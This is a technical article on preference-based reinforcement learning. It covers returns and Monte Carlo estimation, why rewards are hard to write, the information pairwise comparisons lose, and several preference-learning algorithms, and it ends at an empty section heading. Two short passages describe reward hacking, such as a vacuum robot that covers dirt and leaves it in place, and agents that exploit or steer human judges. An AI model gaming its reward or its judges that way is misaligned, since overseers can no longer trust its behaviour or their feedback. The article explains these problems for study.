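# Preference-based reinforcement learning: learning values from pairwise comparisons of actions and trajectories

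## Learning from comparisons instead of rewards

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, from judgements that one piece of behaviour is better than another. These comparisons replace the numerical rewards from which an agent learns by trial and error in standard reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two research groups that introduced it independently in 2011. It treats reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique developers use to steer large language models, as a broader successor. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also uses ratings, corrections and written comments, while preference-based reinforcement learning mostly uses relative judgements. Many papers, however, use the two names interchangeably.

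### States, actions and returns

The *state* of a delivery robot in an office building is a description of its situation, in the simplest case its location. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as turning into the left-hand corridor. Each action leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, since a door that is usually open may be shut. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The policy can specify one action or give each action a probability. Following a policy from start to end produces a *trajectory*, an alternating sequence of states and actions. The standard theory assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the robot's earlier path.

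In ordinary reinforcement learning a designer attaches a reward to each step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the robot gets a reward of −1 for every step, a ten-step trip has a return of −10 without discounting (γ = 1) and about −6.5 with γ = 0.9.

A return measures a single trip, but to choose well, the robot needs to know what return to expect from each action. The *action value*, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. The value of the state itself, V(s), is the average of its action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The *advantage* of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose that at some junction turning left has a value of −6 and turning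 right a value of −10, and that the policy picks each half the time. The junction then has a value of −8, so left has an advantage of +2 and right an advantage of −2. Adding the same constant to both action values would not change the advantages, so they are a natural quantity to estimate when the only evidence comes from comparisons.

### Estimating values by averaging

The robot does not know these values at first. Monte Carlo estimation finds them by trying an action many times and averaging the returns that follow. To value a left turn, the robot starts at the junction, turns left, follows its policy to the end and records the return. It then repeats this run, called a *rollout*, many times. *Monte Carlo Methods*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes the advantages and drawbacks of this approach. The robot needs no map of the building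 or model of how its doors behave. But the typical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of returns, so halving it takes four times as many runs. A robot that always turns left also gathers no evidence about turning right, so some runs have to start with the neglected action, or the policy has to choose at random occasionally.

Averaging returns is more complicated when a trajectory passes through the same place twice. Suppose the robot turns left at a junction with 6 steps to go, circles back, and turns left there again with 2 steps to go. On another trip it turns left there once, with 4 steps to go. The returns are −6, −2 and −4. *First-visit* averaging uses only the first occurrence in each trajectory, so the estimate is the average of −6 and −4, which is −5. *Every-visit* averaging uses all three returns, which gives −4.

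Both estimates approach the true value as visits accumulate. *Reinforcement Learning with Replacing Eligibility Traces* (Singh and Sutton, 1996) showed that, for the tasks it analysed, every-visit averaging is biased and first-visit averaging is not, and that the first-visit method has the lower mean squared error in the long run. The example illustrates the bias. The long trip went in a circle, so it contributed a second return from near its end, which made the left turn look better than it was.

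Work on preference-based reinforcement learning uses the terms "first-visit" and "every-visit" slightly differently from Sutton and Barto. In *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, 2017), a first-visit method uses a rollout to value only the state and action it began with, while an every-visit method also values the later choices. If a trip passes three junctions once each, Sutton and Barto's two methods give the same result because no junction is repeated. Wirth's first-visit method learns only about the first junction, while the every-visit method learns about all three. An agent that learns from scarce human judgements therefore gets much more out of each one with Wirth's every-visit method.

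### Why a designer might give up the reward

All of this requires a reward, which someone has to write. In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) name four problems that make it hard to write one.

One is *reward hacking*, in which the agent collects the reward without doing the job. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera no longer shows any dirt can earn the reward by covering the dirt instead of removing it.

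*Reward shaping* adds guidance to a reward so that the agent learns faster, but it is difficult to do this without changing the goal. Wirth's dissertation gives the example of a simulated bicycle that the agent must keep upright for 500 steps. A reward of 1 for every upright step matches the designer's goal exactly. A penalty for leaning away from the vertical gives the agent more information, and it seemed to work better for learning in Wirth's runs. However, an agent that tips the bicycle over immediately ends the episode and receives a single penalty, which may be smaller than the sum of the many small penalties from a long ride.

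Some outcomes also call for *infinite rewards*. In a cancer-treatment task, the patient's death should be avoided no matter what, but a reward of minus infinity breaks the standard algorithms. The designer has to choose a finite value instead, which implicitly sets how many cures would justify one death.

The last problem is *multi-objective trade-offs*. A designer may care about speed, safety and energy use without knowing how much of one to give up for another. Designers usually try several weightings, look at the behaviour each one produces, and keep the weighting whose behaviour looks best.

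That remedy already compares behaviours, and the argument for preferences is that one might as well start with comparisons. People who cannot put a figure on a course of action can often say which of two they prefer. The idea is old in psychology. Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgement treats such choices as evidence of a hidden scale of utility. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) adds that many real domains have no numerical rewards of their own, and designers make them up to suit the algorithm.

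It is less certain how far comparisons solve the four problems. They spare the designer from having to state an exchange rate. They partly help with the cancer case, since a judge can rank every course in which the patient dies below every course in which the patient lives. But the outcome of a treatment is uncertain, and a ranking of outcomes does not settle how much extra risk of death to accept for a gentler treatment. Reward hacking may also continue in another form, since a person watching the video may miss the same dirt that is hidden from the camera. Kaufmann and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether agents will learn to exploit judges' errors or steer judges towards feedback that is easier to satisfy.

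### What the judge compares

The judge can compare actions, states or whole trajectories, and the choice decides who does the hard work.

An *action preference* is a judgement that one action is better than another in the same state, such as turning left rather than right at a junction. If the judgements concern long-run results, picking the preferred action in every state already gives the best behaviour, so the algorithm only has to generalise to states that nobody has judged. But these judgements are hard to make, because the judge must know where each corridor eventually leads. Asking only about the immediate effect does not help much. Wirth and colleagues point to earlier studies of human advice in which such feedback proved difficult to use. Their explanation is that a short-term judgement holds only in its own state, so there is no way to trade a small gain at one junction against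 a loss at the next. Fürnkranz and colleagues make judging easier by showing rollouts of a given policy, so the judge can see outcomes instead of imagining them.

A *state preference* ranks two situations. The judge no longer has to weigh individual actions but must still predict what will happen from each state. The algorithm has more to do, because it needs to know which actions lead to which states before it can turn the ranking into a policy. The definition of a state preference has changed over time. Wirth and Fürnkranz's early survey, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, took the preference to hold whatever action the agent takes in either state. Under that definition, a judge could hardly prefer a junction with one excellent corridor and one dead end to any other state. The 2017 survey requires only that the better state offer some action that beats every action in the other.

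With a *trajectory preference*, the judge watches two complete runs and says which was better. This is arguably the easiest kind of preference to give. The judge can go by the result or by how the run looked, for instance whether a robot arm moved smoothly or in jerks. Formally, it is also the most general kind, since an action preference is just a preference between two trajectories of a single step. But the algorithm must work out which of the many decisions in a run led to the judge's preference, a problem called *temporal credit assignment*. This is harder if the two runs began in different places, because the judge may have preferred one for its starting position rather than for anything the agent did. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle that case.

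### What a comparison leaves out

A small example shows how much the algorithm has to make up for. The robot starts at junction J1 and later passes J2 and J3. Every step costs the same. It has made the trip by two routes:

| | Steps left from J1 | Steps left from J2 | Steps left from J3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Route B | 14 | 10 | 4 |

The two routes take different actions at all three junctions. The judge looks at both and prefers A.

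With a reward of −1 per step, the robot would have a return for every junction on each route: −10 versus −14 from the start, −6 versus −10 from J2, and −3 versus −4 from J3. The judge's verdict replaces all these numbers with a single bit. Wirth divides the lost information into three kinds.

*Aggregation* is the loss of detail within the trajectory. The judge's preference for A applies to the whole route and gives no information about the quality of any single choice on it. Suppose B had needed only 2 steps from J3 instead of 4. Route B would then have taken 12 steps in all, and the judge would still have preferred A, but an agent would have been wrong to conclude that A's choice at J3 was better.

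*Binarization* is the loss of information about how much better one option is than another. Route A beats both an 11-step route and a 100-step route, and the two comparisons give the same result, even though the 11-step route is nearly as good as A and the 100-step route is far worse.

*Relativization* is the loss of an absolute scale. A preference for route A over route B does not show that A is good, since there may be a five-step route that the robot has never tried. A return of −10 can be compared with the return of any later trip, but a preference for A over B does not rank a third route until somebody compares that route with A or B.

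Judges who sometimes err give back a little of what binarization takes away. The usual way to model them is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each item a score u and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

If the scores are the undiscounted returns, A leads B by 4, and the judge prefers A about 98 per cent of the time. Against an 11-step route, A leads by 1 and the figure drops to 73 per cent; between equal routes it is 50 per cent. The size of a difference can therefore be estimated from how often judges disagree, given enough judgements, but not from a single answer or from a judge who never errs. The percentages also depend on the units of the score. Wirth and colleagues multiply the difference by an extra factor in their formula, and with a factor of 0.25 the same four-step lead yields only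 73 per cent.

The other two losses remain. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the formula's result, so there is still no absolute scale. The score u(A) applies to route A as a whole, and the model doesn't determine how to divide it among the steps without a further assumption.

Such an assumption is hard to choose, because even a person with the full table could divide the credit in more than one way. Both routes reach J2 after 4 steps. Route A then takes 3 steps from J2 to J3 and 3 more to the end, while route B takes 6 and 4. Comparing the routes stretch by stretch splits A's four-step lead into 0, 3 and 1, and gives the choice at J1 no credit. A Monte Carlo estimate would instead compare the steps remaining at each junction. A is then better by 4 at J1, 4 at J2 and 1 at J3, so the choice at J1 gets as much credit as the choice at J2. This second method includes the effects of later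 decisions in the credit for J1, even though a robot that took B's corridor at J1 and followed A from J2 onwards would have taken no more steps than A.

The learner knows less than that person. It can count its own steps, but nobody has told it that the judge cares about the number of steps. It might credit only the opening action, as the algorithm of Fürnkranz and colleagues does, spread the credit over the three junctions that the routes share, or infer a numerical reward for every step. The learner would learn something different from the same verdict in each case, and the methods of the past decade and more differ in which of A's choices they credit and by how much.

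## Estimating which action is better: rollouts and the probabilistic rule

One way to handle the credit problem is to turn each preference between two runs into a preference between two actions in the same state. Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) did this with preference-based approximate policy iteration, which credits only the first action of a run. *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for Learning from Preference-based Feedback* (Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2013) uses a probability calculation to extend the credit to later actions.

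Fürnkranz and colleagues saw a ranking of actions as a compromise between two older approaches. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate a number for every action, which is more than a robot needs to choose well. Choosing to turn left at a junction only requires knowing that left is better than right. Other methods learn only the best action in each state, so they provide no alternative if the designer wants the robot to explore. A ranking provides the second-best action without estimating any numbers.

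### From rollouts to a ranking

The algorithm modifies a 2003 method by Lagoudakis and Parr, which averages the returns of rollouts to find the best action in each state and trains a classifier to predict it. The preference version can do without returns. One round goes as follows:

1. Sample k states.
2. In each sampled state, try every action n times. Each rollout begins with that action and follows the current policy from then on.
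3. For each pair of actions, compare the rollouts that began with one against the rollouts that began with the other. If a statistical test puts one action clearly ahead, store the preference "in this state, a is better than a′".
4. Train a *label ranker* on the stored preferences.
5. Let the new policy take the top-ranked action in every state, and use that policy for the next round.

Step 3 works like a controlled experiment, using repeated runs to separate the effect of the opening action from the effects of later ones. At junction J1 in the delivery robot's building, the choice of corridor made no difference, and route A beat route B because of the choices at J2 and J3. If the algorithm relied on this one comparison, it would store a false preference for A's corridor at J1. Suppose instead that the robot tries each corridor ten times, following a policy that chooses at random after J1.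 It then makes good choices at J2 and J3 about as often in one set of runs as in the other, so the wins roughly balance and the test usually finds no clear winner.

A label ranker takes a situation and puts a fixed set of labels in order. Here the situation is the state and the labels are the actions. Fürnkranz and colleagues used learning by pairwise comparison, which trains a separate model for every pair of actions. Each model gives one action a score between 0 and 1, and the other action gets 1 minus that score. Suppose a robot reaches a junction with three corridors, and the models give left 0.7 against right, left 0.6 against straight on, and right 0.8 against straight on. Left totals 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, right totals 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, and straight on totals 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the robot turns left. The models also make predictions for states that nobody has sampled.

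Three actions need 3 models and seventeen need 136, so storage becomes a problem when there are very many actions. However, the ranker can learn even when only some of the actions have been compared. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of annotated chess games, in which experts mark a blunder with "??" and a good move with "!". These notes might rank only a few of the moves available in a position, but a label ranker can still use them. They had not yet applied their algorithm to chess, because it learned from its own rollouts, whereas the annotations come from games that other people had already played.

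### Two case studies

The first case study tested whether partial evidence about a state is useful. In one task, a cart had to balance an upright pole for more than 1,000 steps. In the other, a car had to leave a steep valley in fewer than 75 steps by rocking back and forth to build momentum. The team ran both tasks with sets of 3, 5, 9 and 17 actions, which differed only in how finely each set divided the available force.

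Lagoudakis and Parr's method learns from a state only if one action is significantly better than all the others. The preference method needs just one pair of actions with a clear winner, even if neither is the best. This makes a large difference as the number of actions grows, as the averages from Fürnkranz and colleagues show:

| Task | Actions | Usable states, best-action method | Usable states, preference method | Usable pairs, best-action method | Usable pairs, preference method |
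|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 3 | 59% | 74% | 39% | 63% |
| Pole | 5 | 40% | 76% | 16% | 58% |
| Pole | 9 | 27% | 78% | 6% | 54% |
| Car | 3 | 32% | 45% | 21% | 35% |
| Car | 5 | 23% | 51% | 9% | 31% |
| Car | 9 | 15% | 54% | 3% | 28% |

With nine actions, each state has 36 pairs of actions. On the pole task, the best-action method got about 2 usable comparisons per state on average, and the preference method got about 20 from the same rollouts. As the number of actions rose, the best-action method succeeded less often, while the preference method's success rate stayed about the same. The success rate also fell for a label ranker trained only on the best-action examples, rewritten as preferences for the best action over each of the others. The preference method's advantage therefore came from the comparisons among lower-ranked actions, not from the ranker itself.

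However, no judge took part in these runs. To allow a fair comparison with the older method, the team computed each preference from average returns, and a single stored preference could require up to 200 rollouts of each action.

Another of their tests matters more for human judges. The team compared only two randomly chosen actions in each state and visited more states instead. For a given number of preferences, this worked about as well as comparing all five actions in a state, but it needed more simulation. Trying all five actions in two states gives up to 20 comparisons, whereas the same amount of simulation spent on two actions in each of five states gives only 5. If human time is scarcer than simulation, there seems to be no need to compare every action in one state before moving to the next.

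The second case study had no numerical reward. It used a simulation of chemotherapy by Zhao and colleagues (2009), in which a patient receives six monthly doses that shrink the tumour but raise toxicity. Zhao and colleagues had solved the task with ordinary reinforcement learning, which required them to choose four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for the patient's death. They noted that these numbers strongly influenced the results.

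Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the numerical rewards with a rule for comparing two courses of treatment. The rule prefers survival to death and treats two deaths as incomparable. If both patients survive, one course is better only if it is no worse on final tumour size or highest toxicity during treatment, and better on at least one of them. For each pair of doses, the algorithm compared ten pairs of rollouts and counted each dose's wins. If the rule decides all ten comparisons, a dose needs at least eight wins to pass the one-sided test they used, at the 10 per cent level.

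They trained the policy on 1,000 simulated patients and tested it on 200 new ones, against four constant doses and a policy that picked doses at random. The learned policy had a lower death rate than the others, and the differences were statistically significant. No random mixture of the constant doses could beat it on both tumour size and toxicity, but some mixture could beat the random policy on both.

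This shows that the algorithm can learn from a partial order, which methods that need a numerical reward cannot use. It is less clear that the algorithm learned to trade tumour size against toxicity. Because a higher dose shrinks the tumour but increases toxicity, two surviving patients on different doses will often be incomparable and give no training example. Survival presumably decided many of the comparisons that did give one, and a policy trained on those comparisons should have a low death rate.

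### Winning often and doing well on average

Counting wins can favour a different action from averaging returns. Suppose one corridor takes 10 steps nine times out of ten, but 100 steps when a door is shut. The other always takes 11 steps. The first corridor wins 90 per cent of the comparisons, although its average trip takes 19 steps. Fürnkranz and colleagues tried both ways of deriving preferences in preliminary runs on the pole and car tasks and saw much the same pattern of results. But the only randomness in those tasks was a little noise on each action, so they had no rare, very bad outcome like the shut door.

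The theoretical part of their paper uses a stricter standard, *stochastic dominance*. A policy dominates another if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to achieve that outcome or a better one. Neither corridor dominates the other, because the first is more likely to take 10 steps or fewer and the second is more likely to take 11 or fewer. The algorithm therefore picks a winner in some cases where neither option dominates.

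In their early survey, Wirth and Fürnkranz pointed out that preferences for whichever policy wins more often can form a cycle. For example, suppose a trip takes 2, 4 or 9 minutes by one corridor, 1, 6 or 8 minutes by a second, and 3, 5 or 7 minutes by a third, with each corridor's three times equally likely. The second corridor is faster than the first, the third is faster than the second, and the first is faster than the third, each in five cases out of nine. A judge who always correctly prefers the shorter trip would still produce this cycle.

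Taking the locally preferred action in every state therefore may not produce the best policy overall. When actions are compared by expected return, switching to a higher-valued action in each state never makes a policy worse. Fürnkranz and colleagues left open what conditions a preference relation must meet for the same to hold. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) addresses a related question, starting from preferences between probability distributions over whole trajectories. Mitten (1974) had assumed separate preferences between policies at every state, which is much more information than a judge of trajectories provides.

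### The cost, and the missing equation

The algorithm's caution is expensive. If a judge compares each rollout of one action with one rollout of every other action, a round takes

k · n · |A|(|A| − 1)/2

verdicts, where |A| is the number of actions. For ten states, ten rollouts and three actions, that is 300. Ten rounds, the limit in both case studies, would take 3,000.

Each comparison applies only to the opening actions, so the algorithm learns nothing about J2 and J3 unless it also starts rollouts there. It discards its stored preferences after every round because they describe the old policy. It must also be able to start a rollout from any sampled state, which usually requires a simulator. Fürnkranz and colleagues acknowledged that this is a strong requirement.

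Ordinary reinforcement learning has a cheaper way to inform one state from another, the *Bellman equation*:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (expected value of the next state)

If the robot finds a shortcut at J3, the value of J3 rises, and the equation then raises the value of any action that leads there. Fürnkranz and colleagues wanted a preference-based version of Q-learning, a standard method that relies on this equation, but said that a preference-based equivalent of the equation was still missing.

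Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, derived such an equation for a different kind of preference. Their judge compares single steps, an action in one state against an action in any other state, and gives a margin of preference. Let c(s, a) be the average margin by which a step beats the steps that the current policy takes in the long run. Then

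Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + (expected value of the next state)

and c does the job of the reward, so standard methods for estimating values still work. The values are relative to the policy's own typical behaviour, so they change whenever the policy does.

When preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, every policy that always takes the same action in a given state may lose to some other policy, and the best policy has to randomise. The 2012 algorithm chooses actions greedily, so it cannot produce such a policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues instead make high-valued actions gradually more likely and return the average behaviour over all rounds. They proved that the shortfall from an optimal policy shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions in which a policy's long-run behaviour settles into a stable pattern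 that doesn't depend on the starting state.

They also tested a neural-network version on 13 simulated control tasks, most of them with preferences computed from a reward. Episodes lasted up to 2,048 steps. They concluded that it learned more efficiently than an earlier preference method, but their criterion was lenient, since it only required the new method's confidence interval to be above the earlier method's or overlap with it. This held in 12 of the 13 tasks.

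None of this helps a judge who has only watched two routes from start to finish, since the equation needs margins between individual steps.

### The probabilistic rule

Wirth and Fürnkranz reached the later states without a Bellman equation. Since routes A and B share all three junctions, the verdict that A is better is also evidence about J2 and J3, though weak evidence, because any of the three choices could have caused it. Their rule calculates how weak. It counts the *overlapping states*, which occur in both runs, and calls an overlapping state *decisive* if the preferred run took the better action there. Write K for the number of overlapping states (unrelated to the k above). The rule assumes the following:

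- The reason for the verdict lies in the overlapping states. This requires the robot to follow an optimal policy everywhere else.
- In a decisive state, the preferred run's action is certainly the better one. In any other overlapping state, the other run's action is better.
- A run that took the better action in p of the K overlapping states wins the comparison with probability p/K.

Before the verdict, the rule treats each junction as a coin toss, with a chance of 1/2 that A took the better corridor. The number p of junctions at which A did better then has a binomial distribution:

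P(p) = C(K, p) / 2ᴷ

Here C(K, p) is the number of ways to choose p junctions out of K. A's overall chance of winning is 1/2, by symmetry. Bayes' theorem gives the distribution of p after the judge has preferred A:

P(p | A preferred) = (p/K) · P(p) / (1/2)

For the three junctions the numbers are:

| Junctions where A did better | Chance before the verdict | Chance that A wins | Chance after the verdict |
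|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/4 |

If p of the three junctions are decisive, then J2, say, is one of them with probability p/3. Averaging over the last column gives

1/4 · 1/3 + 1/2 · 2/3 + 1/4 · 1 = 2/3

so the rule gives A's corridor a probability of 2/3 of being the better one at J2. The calculation is the same for J1 and J3. For any K, the sum is 2/K² times the average of p² under the binomial distribution. That average is K(K + 1)/4, so

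P(a given state is decisive | A preferred) = (K + 1) / (2K)

There is a shorter way to see this. A winning chance of p/K is exactly what one would get from a judge who picks one overlapping state at random and prefers whichever run acted better there. The chance that the judge picked J2 is 1/K, and in that case A's choice at J2 was certainly better. Otherwise the verdict reveals nothing about J2 and the probability stays at 1/2. Combining the two cases gives 1/K + (1 − 1/K)/2, which is the same formula. It exceeds one half by 1/(2K):

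| Overlapping states, K | Probability for each state | Excess over one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.005 |

The excesses always add up to one half, however long the overlap is. Each comparison therefore provides a fixed amount of credit, which the rule divides equally.

In the running example, equal division is clearly wrong. The rule gives each choice 2/3, although most of A's lead came from the stretch after J2 and none from the stretch after J1. It cannot do better because it has no information about step counts, but 2/3 is at least far from certainty. The 2012 algorithm would have used the same verdict only as evidence about J1, where the choice made no difference.

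### From pairs to action scores

The rule compares two actions at a time, but a robot at a junction with several corridors needs one score for each. Wirth and Fürnkranz obtain the scores by *pairwise coupling*, a general name for methods that turn pairwise probabilities into a single probability for each option. They use a formula that Price and colleagues published in 1994:

score(a) = 1 / ( Σ 1/P(a beats a′) − (|A| − 2) )

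The sum runs over all the other actions a′. The formula comes from assuming that each action a has a weight w(a), that the weights add up to 1, and that a beats a′ with probability w(a) / (w(a) + w(a′)). Then 1/P(a beats a′) equals 1 + w(a′)/w(a), and the sum over the other actions is |A| − 2 + 1/w(a). Subtracting |A| − 2 and taking the reciprocal gives w(a).

With only two corridors at J2, the scores are 2/3 and 1/3. Suppose J2 also has a third corridor that the robot has never tried, with a probability of 1/2 against each of the others. A's corridor then scores 1/(1.5 + 2 − 1) = 0.40, the untried one scores 0.33, and B's scores 0.25. These add up to 0.98 because no set of weights fits all three probabilities exactly, but the untried corridor still ranks sensibly between the one that won and the one that lost.

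Losing badly to one rival lowers an action's score more in this formula than in the label ranker's vote. Suppose an action beats two rivals with probability 0.9 each but beats a third with probability only 0.05. It gets 1.85 of 3 possible votes, but its coupled score is only 0.05, because the reciprocal of 0.05 is 20, which is much larger than the other terms.

### How far the assumptions hold

The assumption that the robot behaves optimally outside the overlap cannot hold during learning, because the robot does not yet know the optimal policy. Wirth and Fürnkranz use the current best policy instead. Suppose that B's corridor at J2 leads past a side passage that A never passes, and that the current policy wrongly turns into it and wastes five steps. The judge prefers A because of the side passage, but the rule counts the loss against B's choices at the shared junctions. If the policy is bad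 in that passage, the same error recurs in every comparison, so more comparisons won't remove it. The policy has to improve there, and early in training there are many such places. Chance can cause similar errors, for example if a door happens to be shut on one of the two runs, but these average out.

With a single overlapping state, the rule assigns a probability of exactly 1 to the winner's action and 0 to the loser's, with no allowance for an error by the judge. In the coupling formula, a probability of 0 has an infinite reciprocal, so the action scores zero regardless of its results against other actions. The 2012 algorithm also stores an absolute preference for one action over the other, but only after n rollouts and a statistical test. The probabilistic algorithm partly protects against mistakes by moving the stored value only part of the way toward each new result, but it can still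 treat a single comparison as conclusive.

This would be easy to fix. If a judge reverses a fraction e of verdicts, the same derivation gives an excess of (1 − 2e)/(2K) instead of 1/(2K). The correction matters most when the overlap is short. For a judge who is wrong one time in ten, the probability drops from 1 to 0.9 when K = 1, but only from 0.67 to 0.63 when K = 3.

With long overlaps, the assumed winning chance of p/K may be too pessimistic. It makes a run with 51 better choices out of 100 barely more likely to win than a run with 49. If the judge instead always preferred the run with more good choices, the probability for each junction would be 0.75 instead of 0.67 with three junctions. With 101 junctions it would be about 0.54 instead of 0.505, so its excess over 0.5 would be roughly eight times as large. A real judge probably fits neither assumption, since people may notice one disastrous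 choice and overlook dozens of small ones. The probabilistic rule would then give the disastrous choice far too little credit and the trivial ones too much.

An excess of 1/(2K) also takes many comparisons to detect. If the rule's assumptions about the judge hold, it takes about 4K² comparisons for an action's winning rate to stand two standard errors above one half. That is 36 comparisons for three overlapping states, 400 for ten and 40,000 for a hundred. But each comparison counts towards all K states at once, which is the advantage over crediting only the opening action.

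The rule also starts from a probability of one half for every verdict, whatever the earlier verdicts were. If A beat B ten times in a row, applying Bayes' theorem to all ten verdicts together would raise the probability at each junction from 2/3 to 98 per cent. The algorithm's stored value would never go above 2/3, because each verdict only moves it towards 2/3. This does limited harm to a greedy policy, which needs only the order of the actions. But the rule also ignores earlier evidence when it divides the credit among junctions. If A's choices at J1 and J2 were already known to be the worse ones, A's win would be strong evidence for its choice at J3, but the rule would still give that choice 2/3. Wirth and Fürnkranz kept the starting probability at one half because using the observed frequencies took too much computing time and was numerically unstable.

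Finally, the rule needs runs that pass through exactly the same states. This is reasonable for numbered junctions, but a cart and pole will hardly ever return to exactly the same angle and speed. Wirth and Fürnkranz used a table with an entry for every combination of a state and two actions, so continuous quantities have to be divided into a limited number of cells. Unlike a label ranker, the table doesn't generalise from one cell to the next, which is why their early survey describes the two algorithms as not directly comparable. The later survey by Wirth and colleagues says that the probabilistic rule may learn from fewer preferences than the 2012 algorithm, at the risk of errors when its estimates of credit are wrong.

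## Every-visit preference Monte Carlo

The probabilistic rule gives A's three choices equal credit because it ignores the lengths of the routes, which the robot knows. At J2, the robot had 6 of its 10 steps left on route A and 10 of 14 on route B. *EPMC* (Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2013) uses these lengths to divide the credit for a verdict among the junctions.

EPMC stands for every-visit preference Monte Carlo. In the original paper the name refers to an algorithm with this length-based, or numerical, credit rule. In his dissertation, Wirth uses it for a wider framework that works with either the numerical rule or the probabilistic one. One round goes as follows:

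1. Pick one start state.
2. Produce n runs from it.
3. Ask the judge to compare every pair of runs, which takes n(n − 1)/2 verdicts.
4. Apply the credit rule to each verdict, to get evidence about the actions in every state that the two runs share.
5. Move the stored values part of the way towards the new evidence, and derive the next policy from them.

Comparing every pair of runs takes one verdict for two runs and 45 for ten. Every-visit preference Monte Carlo (EPMC) can learn about J2 and J3 from runs that start at J1, which the 2012 algorithm cannot do.

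### Making runs overlap

Both credit rules need states in which the two runs took different actions. Ordinary runs may not provide any, because a robot that follows the same fixed policy twice will take the same corridor at J2 both times. EPMC therefore changes how the robot moves during a round. On the first run, the robot explores in every state. On later runs it follows its current best policy through places that are new in this round, and when it enters a state that an earlier run has visited, it explores again and tries a different action. (Wirth's pseudocode draws the action at random without ruling out the earlier one, so repeats can occur.)

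Suppose the first run follows route B. The second run starts at J1, which the robot has now seen, so it tries another corridor. The passages beyond that corridor were not on route B, so the robot follows its best policy there. At J2 it explores again. The two runs therefore tend to differ at the junctions where a comparison is informative.

This also helps satisfy the probabilistic rule's assumption that the robot acts optimally outside the shared states. The first run violates that assumption because the robot explores everywhere, so it may lose the comparison through a bad choice in a corridor the other run never entered. Every comparison includes this exploratory run when there are two runs per round, but only 9 of the 45 comparisons do when there are ten.

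### Exploring without settling too early

Choosing a corridor is like choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts, a problem known as a *multi-armed bandit*. The robot has to balance trying unfamiliar corridors against using the one that looks best. A robot learning from preferences has more to discover than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because it must learn what the judge likes as well as where the corridors lead.

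Wirth adapted EXP3, a bandit algorithm that Auer and colleagues published in 1995. It makes no assumption that payouts stay the same, so it never stops trying any of the options. The probability of choosing action a is

P(a) = η/|A| + (1 − η) · exp(η·G(a)/|A|) / Σ exp(η·G(b)/|A|)

where |A| is the number of actions, the sum runs over all actions b, and η is a setting between 0 and 1. G(a) is a running total. In every round it grows by the current estimate of the action's value, divided by the probability of choosing that action, which gives extra weight to rarely chosen actions. In ordinary EXP3 the payouts are numbers from outside. Here the estimates come from the judge's verdicts.

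Suppose a junction has three corridors with totals of 10, 5 and 0, and η is 0.35. The robot then chooses them about 46, 31 and 22 per cent of the time. However much the totals differ, no corridor's probability can fall below 0.35/3, or about 12 per cent. A smaller η lowers this minimum but also makes the robot respond more slowly to differences between the totals, so it still explores. When the designer evaluates the policy, the robot stops exploring and always takes the action that looks best.

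### Dividing credit by length

The numerical rule starts from the assumption that the judge ranks runs by a return that the learner cannot see. The return of one run is then some multiple x of the other's:

R(A) = x · R(B)

If every reward is positive, a preference for A means that x is above 1. If every step is a cost, both returns are negative and a preference for A means that x is below 1. The designer has to know in advance which case applies. Neither rule works for a task that mixes gains and costs. A return of +5 is −1 times a return of −5, and vice versa, so comparing x with 1 no longer shows which return is better.

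In Monte Carlo estimation, the return of a run is a sample of the value of its opening action. The same ratio therefore applies to the two action values, Q(s, a) = x · Q(s, a′), and the *relative Q-value* is

Q_rel(s, a, a′) = x − 1

If x is 0.76 and the values are costs, the relative Q-value is −0.24, so a costs 24 per cent less than a′. The learner can store this figure even when both costs are unknown.

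The first obstacle is that the verdict shows only whether the ratio x is above or below 1. The rule therefore sets x to 1, which Wirth describes as treating the preferred run as "at least slightly better". This deliberately understates the difference. The second obstacle is that x describes complete runs, while the learner also needs a ratio y for the part of each run after a shared state.

To get from x to y, the rule assumes that rewards vary little along a run. Each step of route A then contributes roughly the same amount r_A, and each step of route B roughly r_B. The two averages may differ, and the learner knows neither. The return is the average multiplied by a discounted length:

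D(n) = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ = (1 − γⁿ⁺¹) / (1 − γ)

Wirth's sum starts at step 0 and includes step n, so a route of n steps has n + 1 terms. Write N for the full length of a route and m for the number of steps left at the shared state. Then

x = r_A·D(N_A) / (r_B·D(N_B))

y = r_A·D(m_A) / (r_B·D(m_B))

Dividing the second equation by the first removes the unknown averages:

y = x · [D(m_A)/D(N_A)] / [D(m_B)/D(N_B)]

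Each bracket is the share of a route's return that is still to come. When x is 1, y is the ratio of the two shares.

### The two routes again

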